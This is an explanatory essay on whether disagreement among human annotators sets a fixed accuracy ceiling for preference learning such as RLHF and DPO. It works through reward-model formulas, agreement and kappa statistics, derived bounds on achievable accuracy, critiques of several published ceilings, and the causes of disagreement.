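# Does annotator disagreement set a fixed ceiling on preference learning?

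## How models are trained on human comparisons

Preference learning is the stage of training where a language model learns from human judgements of which of two answers is better. People often disagree about these judgements. Ball argues in *CAPE*, a preprint of December 2025, that this disagreement sets a fixed ceiling on how well the trained model can perform. The opposing view is that more labels, larger models and better use of computation can keep reducing the error.

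The standard form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers developed it on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarising text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its wide reputation to the release of ChatGPT. Part of its appeal is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, expected the method to help most where people have strong intuitions that are hard to turn into rules. In such cases no written standard settles which answer is right, so some disagreement is to be expected.

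### From a prompt to a trained policy

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to respond to a professor's email about a delayed assignment. One answer suggests apologising, giving a reason and naming a new deadline. The other begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time." A person called an annotator reads both and picks the one they think is better. Zeng and colleagues treat the polite answer as the clear winner, though an annotator who likes short answers could reasonably pick the blunt one.

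Developers collect comparisons in different ways. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and largely left them to decide what "helpful" meant. The workers also marked how strongly they preferred their choice. The team discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences, where annotators felt least sure, and counted all the others equally. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through a screening test and gave them detailed instructions. The contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

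In both cases, the stored record consists of a prompt, the answer one person chose and the answer they rejected. It does not include the preference probability p, which is the probability that a randomly drawn annotator would prefer the first answer.

The next step is to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects the two rewards r1 and r2 with the annotator's choice:

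P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r1 − r2)))

If the reward model gives the polite answer a reward of 1.5 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula yields a probability of 0.73 that an annotator prefers the polite answer. A difference of 0 yields 0.5, and a difference of 3 yields 0.95. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

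Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from an older theory of choice, previously applied to perception and urban travel. In that theory, a person perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance and chooses the option with the higher total. If the disturbances are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the choice probabilities are exactly those given by the formula. The formula assigns each answer one reward, shared by all annotators. When developers pool labels from many people, lasting differences in taste therefore become part of the random term, along with lapses of attention, and the formula does not separate the two.

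Training adjusts the reward model so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the same curve as above and the logarithm is natural. With rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the polite answer and 1.31 if the annotator chose the blunt one. A label for the polite answer pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 0.27, the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. A label for the blunt answer pushes them together with a force of 0.73. If 73 annotators out of 100 choose the polite answer, the forces cancel at a difference of about 1, which is the logarithm of the odds 73 to 27. A data set with one label per pair offers no such tally, and the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

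Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models' scores matched people's choices on unseen pairs. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely, but those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

The last step trains the policy, the language model that writes the answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. No annotator takes part. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts without any human labels for this step. The policy does not simply chase the highest score, however. Its training objective is

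average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this step. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in what the policy produces.

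This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the polite and the blunt answer. With β = 1, when the best policy writes one of the two, it writes the polite one 73 percent of the time, which matches the split among the annotators. With β = 0.5 the share is 88 percent, and with β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9 percent. A divided pool of annotators can therefore produce a policy that almost always chooses the majority's answer over the other, without any change in the labels or the reward model. If developers push this training too far, the reward score can keep rising while the quality people see falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

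Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and does without a separate reward model. The derivation takes the exact solution and solves it for the reward, which equals β × log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt; π is the policy's probability of the answer and π_ref the reference model's. That extra term is a sum over all possible answers, far too costly to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels, and what remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

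loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the policy ranks the two in the wrong order. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based training. DPO is simpler, but it does little to address annotator disagreement because it uses the same labels and also assumes one reward per answer.

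### Agreement rate and kappa

The most direct measure of disagreement is the agreement rate A, the share of comparisons on which two annotators from the same pool choose the same answer. The disagreement rate is 1 − A. For Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, A was 72.6 percent among the annotators who produced the training data and 77.3 percent in a separate group that had not taken the screening test. Bai and colleagues report about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Because these are two different pools, that figure is not a value of A and is not directly comparable to the OpenAI figures.

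People can prefer a trained model's answers more often than annotators agree with each other. Annotators preferred the answers of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model to those of the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time. Those answers presumably differed more in quality than answers from similar models do, which makes it easier for annotators to agree on the better one.

Two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Kappa statistics correct for this. In the form that *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out,

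κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

where C is the agreement that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Nobody observes C directly. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, estimates it from how often each annotator uses each label.

Suppose two annotators compare a new model's answers with an old model's on 100 prompts and agree on 80. If each picks the new model 50 times, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6. If each picks the new model 85 times, chance agreement rises to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and kappa drops to 0.055/0.255, or about 0.22. Kappa is lower in the second case, although the agreement rate is the same, because two annotators who both choose the new model so often would agree on most prompts even if their choices didn't depend on the prompt.

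The correction for chance agreement can also be too large. In a medical trial, *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters reached 97 percent agreement on one checklist item, but kappa was only 0.027 because the ratings were so heavily skewed towards one answer. Such a low kappa would misleadingly suggest that the raters hardly agreed. Cohen's version has drawn criticism in recent years, and Gwet's rival estimate of chance agreement has become more popular.

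Converting agreement to kappa is often simple for preference data. If the interface shuffles which answer comes first, and each annotator picks the first answer about half the time, C is 0.5 and kappa equals 2A − 1. On that assumption, the 72.6 percent agreement at OpenAI corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Both numbers describe the same labels, but the kappa sounds much worse, so papers can only be compared safely once it is clear which measure each one uses.

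### Four quantities that go by the name of scale

In claims about whether "more compute" or "more scale" will overcome annotator disagreement, these terms can refer to at least four quantities, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The size of a reward model is the number of adjustable parameters in the network that scores answers. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. A reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training one as large as the policy could be unstable.

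People have to produce preference labels, so more computing power does not increase their number. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers. When the team reviewed its crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80 percent of the data. A large dataset can therefore contain few independent opinions, and more labels from the same 20 people would add little information about anyone else's preferences. Pairs taken from a single ranking are also closely related. Ouyang and colleagues found that this made a reward model overfit after one pass through the shuffled pairs, so they had to process all the pairs for a prompt together. The value of new labels also depends on which pairs they cover. A hundred judgements of one pair give a good estimate of p for that pair, while one judgement on each of a hundred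 pairs covers more comparisons but leaves each p uncertain.

Policy optimization is the amount of training that pushes the policy towards high scores. Researchers measure it by the number of training samples or by the KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues observed that reward grew roughly with the square root of that divergence for much of training. Policy optimization uses computation but adds no new information about what people prefer. In their "online" variant, Bai and colleagues did add new information by having crowdworkers compare the updated policy's responses about once a week and retraining the reward model on those comparisons.

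Finally, developers can vary how much computation a model spends judging each answer. An ordinary reward model processes an answer once and outputs a number. A judging model is a language model that compares or grades answers in words, and developers can let it reason at length before its verdict or take the majority of several verdicts. The extra computation may well catch a factual error that a hurried annotator missed, but it is much less obvious how more computation could settle a disagreement between a student who wants a tactful email and one who wants a short one.

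### Human comparisons beside automatic checks

Human comparisons are now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert's account of current practice, updated in September 2026, puts preference training between instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this newest method, a program checks the model's answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) describes it as a variant of RLHF for tasks such as mathematics and code, where a checker can replace costly human judgements.

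Annotators cannot disagree about a reward that a program computes, so any ceiling their disagreement sets would apply mainly to what is still trained on preferences. Lambert associates preference training with style, subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, and a smaller gain in capability, and he notes that its data are noisier than those used in instruction tuning. Even in preference training, people do not supply every label. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work in which a language model produced the comparisons for traits such as harmlessness, and humans wrote only a rubric. People can still disagree about the wording of the rubric, but they do so before the model compares any answers.

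## What a disagreement rate implies about achievable accuracy

An annotator disagreement rate determines only a range for the highest accuracy a model can reach in predicting annotators' choices. Disagreement on 30 percent of comparisons therefore does not imply a ceiling of 70 percent. Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, comes close to that inference by stating that RLHF and DPO "plateau at human disagreement", which Ball puts at 30 to 50 percent on subtle comparisons. Across much of that interval, the range of possible ceilings is more than ten percentage points wide.

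### From agreement to a ceiling

For a pair of answers with preference probability p, two annotators drawn independently from the same pool both choose the first answer with probability p² and both choose the second with probability (1 − p)². Their chance of agreeing is therefore p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 when p = 0.8. The agreement rate A is the average of this chance over all pairs of answers.

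A model that always predicted the answer most annotators prefer would match a randomly drawn annotator with probability max(p, 1 − p), which is 0.8 in the example. A second annotator would match less often because one time in five he or she holds the minority view, which only 20 percent of the pool shares.

The accuracy ceiling for predicting one annotator's choice is the average of max(p, 1 − p) over all pairs. From here on, C stands for this ceiling, not for the chance agreement in the kappa formula. The remaining error, 1 − C, is the Bayes error, which Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) write as the average of min(p, 1 − p) in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*. More data and computation cannot reduce the Bayes error while the labels, pairs and annotators stay the same.

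Two inequalities connect the ceiling with the agreement rate:

A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Both follow from a little algebra. Let m be the larger of p and 1 − p, so that m lies between 0.5 and 1. On a single pair, the ideal model's advantage over a second annotator is

m − [m² + (1 − m)²] = (2m − 1)(1 − m)

Neither factor is negative, so A never exceeds C. A and C are equal only when m is 0.5, where annotators split evenly, or 1, where they are unanimous.

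The upper bound follows from writing the chance of agreement on one pair as (1 + (2m − 1)²)/2. Averaging over all pairs shows that 2A − 1 is the mean of (2m − 1)², and 2C − 1 is the mean of 2m − 1. A mean of squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so (2C − 1)² ≤ 2A − 1, and solving for C gives the bound. The two sides are equal only if m is the same for every pair.

This upper bound is an old result about nearest-neighbor classification. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) studied a rule that gives a new case the label of the most similar known case. With enough data, the known case has almost the same p as the new one, so the rule errs about as often as two independent labels for the same case differ. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) restates the result that this error is at most 2R(1 − R),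 where R is the Bayes error, or irreducible error. The disagreement rate is therefore at most twice the irreducible error.

Suppose A is 0.70. Annotators could be unanimous on 40 percent of the pairs and choose at random on the other 60 percent, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The ideal model is then always right on the unanimous pairs and right half the time on the rest, so C is also 0.70. More labels of this kind would not improve a reward model that already scores 70 percent.

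The same agreement rate arises if every pair is equally contested, with 81.6 percent of annotators on one side. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.816² + 0.184² = 0.70, but a model that always picks the majority's choice is right 81.6 percent of the time. A reward model at 70 percent would have almost 12 points of excess error, which better training could remove. Real data presumably lie between these extremes, and the disagreement rate alone doesn't show where.

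| Disagreement rate | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 80% | 88.7% |
| 30% | 70% | 81.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 72.4% |
| 45% | 55% | 65.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

OpenAI's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time, which puts the ceiling on accuracy between 72.6 and 83.6 percent. When kappa (κ) equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, the bounds are (1 + κ)/2 and (1 + √κ)/2.

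### Why disagreement cannot average more than 50 percent

If an annotator prefers the first response in a pair with probability p, two independently drawn annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 0.5, so the average over many pairs cannot exceed 50 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only if annotators are evenly split on every pair. A measured rate can be slightly higher, because samples are finite and because two different people from a small pool are not quite independent draws. In a pool of 20 that splits ten to ten, two different members disagree 52.6 percent of the time.

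At 50 percent disagreement, the top of Ball's range, one annotator's choice gives no information about another's. The opposing forces in reward-model training, described earlier, would cancel at a reward difference of zero for every pair, and no model of any size could predict new labels better than chance. Some especially subtle pairs may produce that much disagreement, but a whole data set cannot if reward models learn to predict unseen choices from it. At the bottom of the range, a model could be right more than 80 percent of the time.

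### A published ceiling of 71.4 percent

Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate as the ceiling on accuracy. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the label. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4 percent of the time.

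The team then trained a model to write a grading rubric for each research question, and a second model used that rubric to score the two reports. In 65.68 percent of held-out pairs, the report that the experts preferred got the higher score. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4 percent "a practical upper bound for any preference-driven model trained on these labels". They conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs and little of it from the model's capacity.

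The agreement rate does not support this conclusion. The ceiling on accuracy in predicting one expert's choice could be as low as 71.4 percent or as high as (1 + √0.428)/2, or 82.7 percent.

The test labels were also majority votes, which are easier to predict than single votes. If a share m of the pool prefers one report, the majority of three experts chooses it with probability

m³ + 3m²(1 − m)

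If m = 0.827 on every pair, the ceiling against a majority vote of three is about 92 percent. If the pairs are instead a mixture of unanimous ones and coin flips, the ceiling stays at 71.4 percent, because the majority of three coin flips is still a coin flip. The ceiling against the labels the team actually used therefore lies between 71.4 and about 92 percent.

The choice between these values changes how good the model looks. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The model has covered about 73 percent of the distance from guessing to the ceiling if the ceiling is 71.4 percent, but only 37 percent if the ceiling is 92 percent. In the second case, much of its error is excess error.

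*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models rate the quality of scientific figures, distinguishes agreement between individual raters from agreement with the mean rating. Two human raters came within one point of each other 71.5 percent of the time, while the best system came within one point of the mean human rating 93.4 percent of the time. The paper warns that these are different quantities and that the higher one does not show superhuman judgement. The mean is easier to predict because an average of several ratings varies less than a single rating.

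### Why three votes per pair are not enough

Lv and colleagues also report that all three experts agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. With three raters, this unanimity rate adds no new information, so it can't show how the disagreement is spread, such as whether many of the pairs are coin flips.

Three experts form three pairs of people. If all three choose the same report, all three pairs agree. If they split two to one, exactly one pair agrees. With U as the share of unanimous panels, it follows that A = U + (1 − U)/3, and hence

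U = (3A − 1)/2

With three raters per comparison, an agreement rate of 71.4 percent implies a unanimity rate of 57.1 percent, regardless of how disagreement is distributed across comparisons. The reported rate is 57.8 percent, and rounding cannot explain the difference. Some comparisons may have had extra raters, since the paper gives the number of raters as "at least 3 experts" in one place and three in another.

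With a fourth vote, the two extremes start to look different. At the same agreement rate of 71.4 percent, they predict these splits:

| Split among four raters | Unanimous pairs mixed with coin flips | Every pair equally contested |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 50% | 47% |
| 3 to 1 | 29% | 41% |
| 2 to 2 | 21% | 12% |

The share of even splits is the clearest indicator of where the ceiling lies, and a few thousand pairs would be more than enough to distinguish a 21 percent share from a 12 percent share. A fourth opinion on just part of the data would have shown whether the ceiling was closer to 71 or 92 percent.

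Estimating m by the largest vote share on each pair and averaging these estimates makes the ceiling look too high when each pair has few votes. With one vote per pair, the share is always 100 percent. If three raters toss coins, the average majority share is 75 percent, although nobody can predict their votes correctly more than half the time.

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) introduced the direct method of estimating the Bayes error from such vote shares. Ushio and colleagues proved that, with a finite number of votes, the method's average estimate never exceeds the true Bayes error and is usually below it. When opinion clearly favors one side, this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of votes per item, but for items close to an even split it can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small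 photographs, about 50 votes per image kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points. Those images are easy, however, and preference pairs are often much closer to an even split. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses the same problem for emotion labels, where the computed ceiling also depends on the estimator.

### A measured ceiling with five designers

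Studies with larger panels provide the best data for narrowing the range. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers in two groups of five compared images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. Every pair received five votes. The designers voted 5 to 0 on 17.3 percent of the pairs, 4 to 1 on 36.1 percent and 3 to 2 on 46.6 percent.

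Zhu and colleagues derive two ceilings from these splits. The first is 0.741, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. The second is 0.767, the accuracy of a hypothetical predictor that is always right when at least four designers agree and right half the time on 3-to-2 splits.

The figure of 0.741 overstates accuracy because it is the average of the largest vote share, which counts each designer's own vote towards the majority that the designer is supposed to match. Five people tossing coins would score 0.6875. (The paper lists 0.625 for random raters, but the split frequencies it gives for them average to 0.6875.) Leaving out the designer's own vote and counting ties as half lowers the accuracy to about 0.60.

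The formula for the disciplined predictor has a related flaw. It counts every 4-to-1 split as predictable by a model, although coin flips also produce such splits. If five annotators chose by flipping coins, the formula would again give 0.6875.

The splits imply an agreement rate of 57.6 percent. By the bounds derived above, the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice must lie between 57.6 and 69.5 percent, so no predictor could reach 74.1 percent against individual designers' choices.

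Five votes also allow a narrower estimate, because they determine the average of (2m − 1)⁴ as well as that of (2m − 1)². The average of the squares is 0.152. The average of the fourth powers would also be 0.152 if the data were a mixture of unanimous pairs and coin flips, and 0.023 if every pair were equally contested. The observed splits give about 0.050, which is much closer to the equally contested case.

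With both averages fixed, the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is between about 63 and 69 percent, and the ceiling for predicting the majority of five is between about 70 and 81 percent. These ranges treat the five designers as random draws from a larger pool, which is a strong assumption for such small groups. The disciplined predictor's 76.7 percent falls within the second range, so it is a plausible estimate of the ceiling but not a strict limit. Zhu and colleagues advise readers to suspect an error if a model scores above 78 percent on these data, but that threshold may be too low.

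The correction also changes how their model compares with a single designer. They trained a small network on the designers' choices, and it matched the panel's majority on 61.1 percent of the pairs. They place it about 13 points below a single designer, but the corrected figure for a designer is about 60 percent, roughly the same as the network's.

The network is still well short of the ideal predictor. When all five designers agreed, it matched them only 65.3 percent of the time, although these should be the easiest pairs. Changing the network's width and other standard settings had left accuracy at around 58 percent. Accuracy rose to 61.1 percent when the team let the network compare the two images directly instead of scoring each one separately. The earlier plateau came at least partly from the model's design, so a flat accuracy curve is not by itself evidence that a model has reached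 the ceiling set by its labels.

### A measured ceiling with fifteen listeners

*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues, 2026) examined whether automatic quality scores pick the speech clip that listeners prefer. In one data set, fifteen listeners judged each pair of clips from four commercial speech systems. The researchers split the fifteen at random into two halves and compared each half's majority verdict. The halves agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely more often than chance. On BVCC, a collection of older synthetic speech with audible defects, halves agreed 81 percent of the time.

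The same bounds apply if each half-panel counts as one annotator. An agreement rate of 53 percent puts the ceiling for predicting a half-panel's verdict between 53 and 62 percent. A single listener's vote is harder to predict. The majority vote of all fifteen listeners is somewhat easier to predict, with a ceiling of at most roughly 67 percent if each half has about seven members.

Asonitis and colleagues nevertheless give a "human ceiling" of 76.4 percent for the commercial systems, which is the share of listeners who sided with the majority on pairs that had a clear majority. Selecting pairs by their vote results inflates this figure. Fifteen people voting at random would on average put 60 percent of their votes on the winning side, and discarding the close results would raise that share further.

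The best individual quality score picked the majority's clip on 52.8 percent of all commercial pairs, far below 76.4 percent. However, the half-panel result suggests that listeners had little shared preference for a score to predict. The team treats the half-panel agreement as a stricter reference point and attributes the scores' poor performance on clean speech to the listeners' near-chance agreement. Its tests with deliberately damaged clips support that explanation, since the scores still detected added noise, pauses and changes of pitch.

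On BVCC, by contrast, the published ceiling of 88.7 percent is too low, since an automatic score called SCOREQ reached 90.9 percent. The ceiling measures how often individual listeners agree with the majority, but SCOREQ was tested against the panel's average ratings. A model that has learned what most listeners prefer can score higher on that test than a typical listener.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates its upper bounds in a similar way, from the average match between one person's ratings and the combined ratings. It cautions that models may exceed these bounds because they are only estimates. Even without estimation error, an ideal predictor could match the combined ratings better than the average person does.

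### Changing the labels, the pairs or the annotators

The accuracy ceiling also depends on how people produce the labels. Ushio and colleagues describe an image classifier whose error rate on CIFAR-10 was below the estimated minimum. The estimate came from people who saw only tiny, blurred versions of the photographs, while the test labels were based on the full-size originals. The estimate therefore applied to a harder labelling task, and the classifier had not beaten a mathematical limit.

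The source of the labels matters in medicine too. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports that experts agree on whether a recording of brain activity is abnormal in roughly 82 to 88 percent of cases. That range did not limit the accuracy of models on a data set labelled by a single team, because a model can learn one team's habits. A reward model could likewise predict one consistent annotator's preferences well, even if that annotator often disagrees with everyone else.

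Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Lv and colleagues filtered out weak reports and kept the two best for each question, because a model learns little from obvious choices. Agreement on such pairs will usually be lower than on a mixture of good and bad answers. Agreement also varied by topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts, which puts the ceiling on accuracy in predicting a single expert's choice between 75 and 85 percent in law and between 67 and 79 percent in the arts.

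None of these figures limits how good the answers can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that agreement between annotators does not directly show how accurate they are against the true label, where one exists. If 80 percent of annotators prefer a confident but false answer, a model that predicts their choices well will rank the false answer higher.

An accuracy ceiling therefore applies only to a particular kind of label, set of pairs and pool of annotators. Ball's argument uses a figure of 30 to 50 percent but describes the pairs only loosely, as "subtle comparisons", and doesn't specify the kind of label or the pool of annotators, so the figure cannot give a ceiling for preference learning in general.

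## Why annotators disagree and what reduces it

The accuracy ceiling can rise if annotators come to agree more, so it is fixed only if nobody can reduce their disagreement. Ball holds that nobody can, because two people who differ about which answer is more helpful "are often both right according to their own values", and better guidelines would only make the measurement of their difference more precise. This fairly describes lasting differences in taste or values. But annotators also disagree because they overlook an error, the prompt is ambiguous, or they have no firm view, and some of these causes are much easier to remove than others.

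### Five causes of disagreement

Some disagreements are mistakes. Suppose a user asks when the world will end, and one answer repeats the question word for word while the other tries to answer it. An annotator who picks the repetition probably hasn't read it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a person who gave such a repetition 47 points out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another.

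Other differences are too small to perceive. If one summary of a post about a beach date ends with "What should I bring?" and the other with "Any tips on what to bring?", annotators may read both carefully and still choose almost at random.

Unclear prompts and instructions cause disagreement even among careful readers. One user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The first answer was an introduction in ordinary prose, written as if by the server, while the second contained a database prompt and a question about what to do next. Both are sensible readings of the request. The instructions given to annotators can be just as ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and easy to act on to a third.

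People also have stable differences in values or taste, which researchers call preference heterogeneity. When asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of advice and another wrote 53. Some annotators will always prefer the longer answer, and others the shorter one.

Finally, annotators may rate answers without having a settled preference. Suppose a user asks whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one answer declines to take a side while the other says no. The same annotator might find the neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated a neutral answer to this question 87 and, on another occasion, 54.

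The causes call for different remedies:

| Cause | More votes on the same pair | Clearer instructions or prompts | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | Yes, if most people notice the error | A little | Yes |
| Differences too small to perceive | Only with very many votes, and only if a slight preference exists | Only by adding a tie-breaking rule | Rarely |
| Unclear prompts or instructions | No | Yes | Yes, if the agreed reading goes into the instructions |
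| Stable differences in values or taste | No | Only by imposing one side's preference | Only if one side persuades the other |
| No settled preference | Random changes average out, but effects of wording and order remain | Partly | Perhaps, by helping people form a view |

Collecting more votes makes the majority's choice more reliable, but it doesn't make individual annotators agree. It therefore helps only if the majority's choice is what we want to know. It can also be expensive. If 55 percent of a large pool prefers one answer, the majority of a three-vote panel has only a 57 percent chance of picking that answer, and raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 270 votes.

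### How much of it is taste?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence for Ball's view in *Diverging Preferences*. They examined the individual votes in two collections of preference data: MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

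To find out why, the team read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes. Length was the most common, affecting 38 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 44 percent in HelpSteer2. Formatting was a cause in 20 and 32 percent, unclear prompts in 20 and 22 percent, and errors in the answers in 14 and 24 percent. In MultiPref, 20 percent of the pairs involved two refusals that differed in how they turned the user down. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

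The evidence for that conclusion is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers. They did not ask the annotators for their reasons or have anyone judge a pair twice. When one answer is nearly seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but annotators who chose at random would have produced the same split. The list also has no category for people without a settled preference, so any such cases must be counted in other categories. The data never included pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference, which makes near-ties look rarer than they are. Developers can do something about unclear prompts, which account for about a fifth of the diverging pairs.

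Zhang and colleagues also showed that disagreement depends partly on the text. They trained reward models to predict both which answer people would prefer and how much their opinions would vary. The best models could tell a pair of answers that sharply divided annotators from a pair on which they agreed about 62 percent of the time on MultiPref and 65 percent on HelpSteer2, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Random slips would be hard to predict from the text. Disagreement caused by differences in taste would be easier to predict, but so would disagreement caused by ambiguous prompts.

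### Asking the same person twice

Repeated judgements by the same person can separate stable differences from passing ones. Let q be the probability that a particular annotator chooses the first answer when judging a pair afresh. The preference probability p is the average of q over all annotators. Two different annotators disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and one annotator contradicts his or her own earlier choice with an average probability of 2q(1 − q). A little algebra connects the two:

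disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = 2 × variance of q

The variance of q measures stable differences between annotators. If half of them always prefer the long answer about the necklace and half always prefer the short one, two annotators disagree half the time, but none of them contradict themselves. If everyone chooses at random, annotators contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, and the variance is zero. If annotators in a data set disagree with each other 30 percent of the time and with themselves 20 percent of the time, stable differences account for 10 of the 30 points. The other 20 are label noise, which would average out over enough judgements.

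The calculation assumes that annotators don't remember their first choice, since memory would make them look more consistent than they are. It also can't distinguish taste from a lasting misunderstanding. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will be perfectly consistent, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, but will still disagree with one who reads it as "supportive".

Developers rarely collect the data for this comparison, but Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected similar data for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. In their study, 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data, with two annotators for each pair. Each annotator judged the same pairs twice, at different times, once by rating each answer separately from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two answers. Either format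 could result in no preference.

Two annotators choosing directly gave the same verdict 59 percent of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each annotator's direct choices with those implied by that person's own ratings, and the two matched only 60 percent of the time. Annotators therefore agreed with themselves across formats barely more often than with each other within one format. The gap in kappa is larger, at 0.50 for self-agreement against 0.40 between annotators, so some stable differences probably exist. Self-agreement would also have been higher if annotators had repeated the same task, because some of the changes must come from switching between ratings and choices. Even so, the result does not suggest that annotators held firm, opposing views about most pairs.

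The two formats also produced disagreement on mostly different pairs. The size of the disagreement on a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the most disputed cases overlapped by about a quarter. Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that very few pairs are ambiguous regardless of how one asks. That inference is somewhat too strong with only two annotators per pair, because whether two people disagree is a poor measure of how divided a larger pool would be. The correlation would therefore be low even if the same pairs were contested in both formats.

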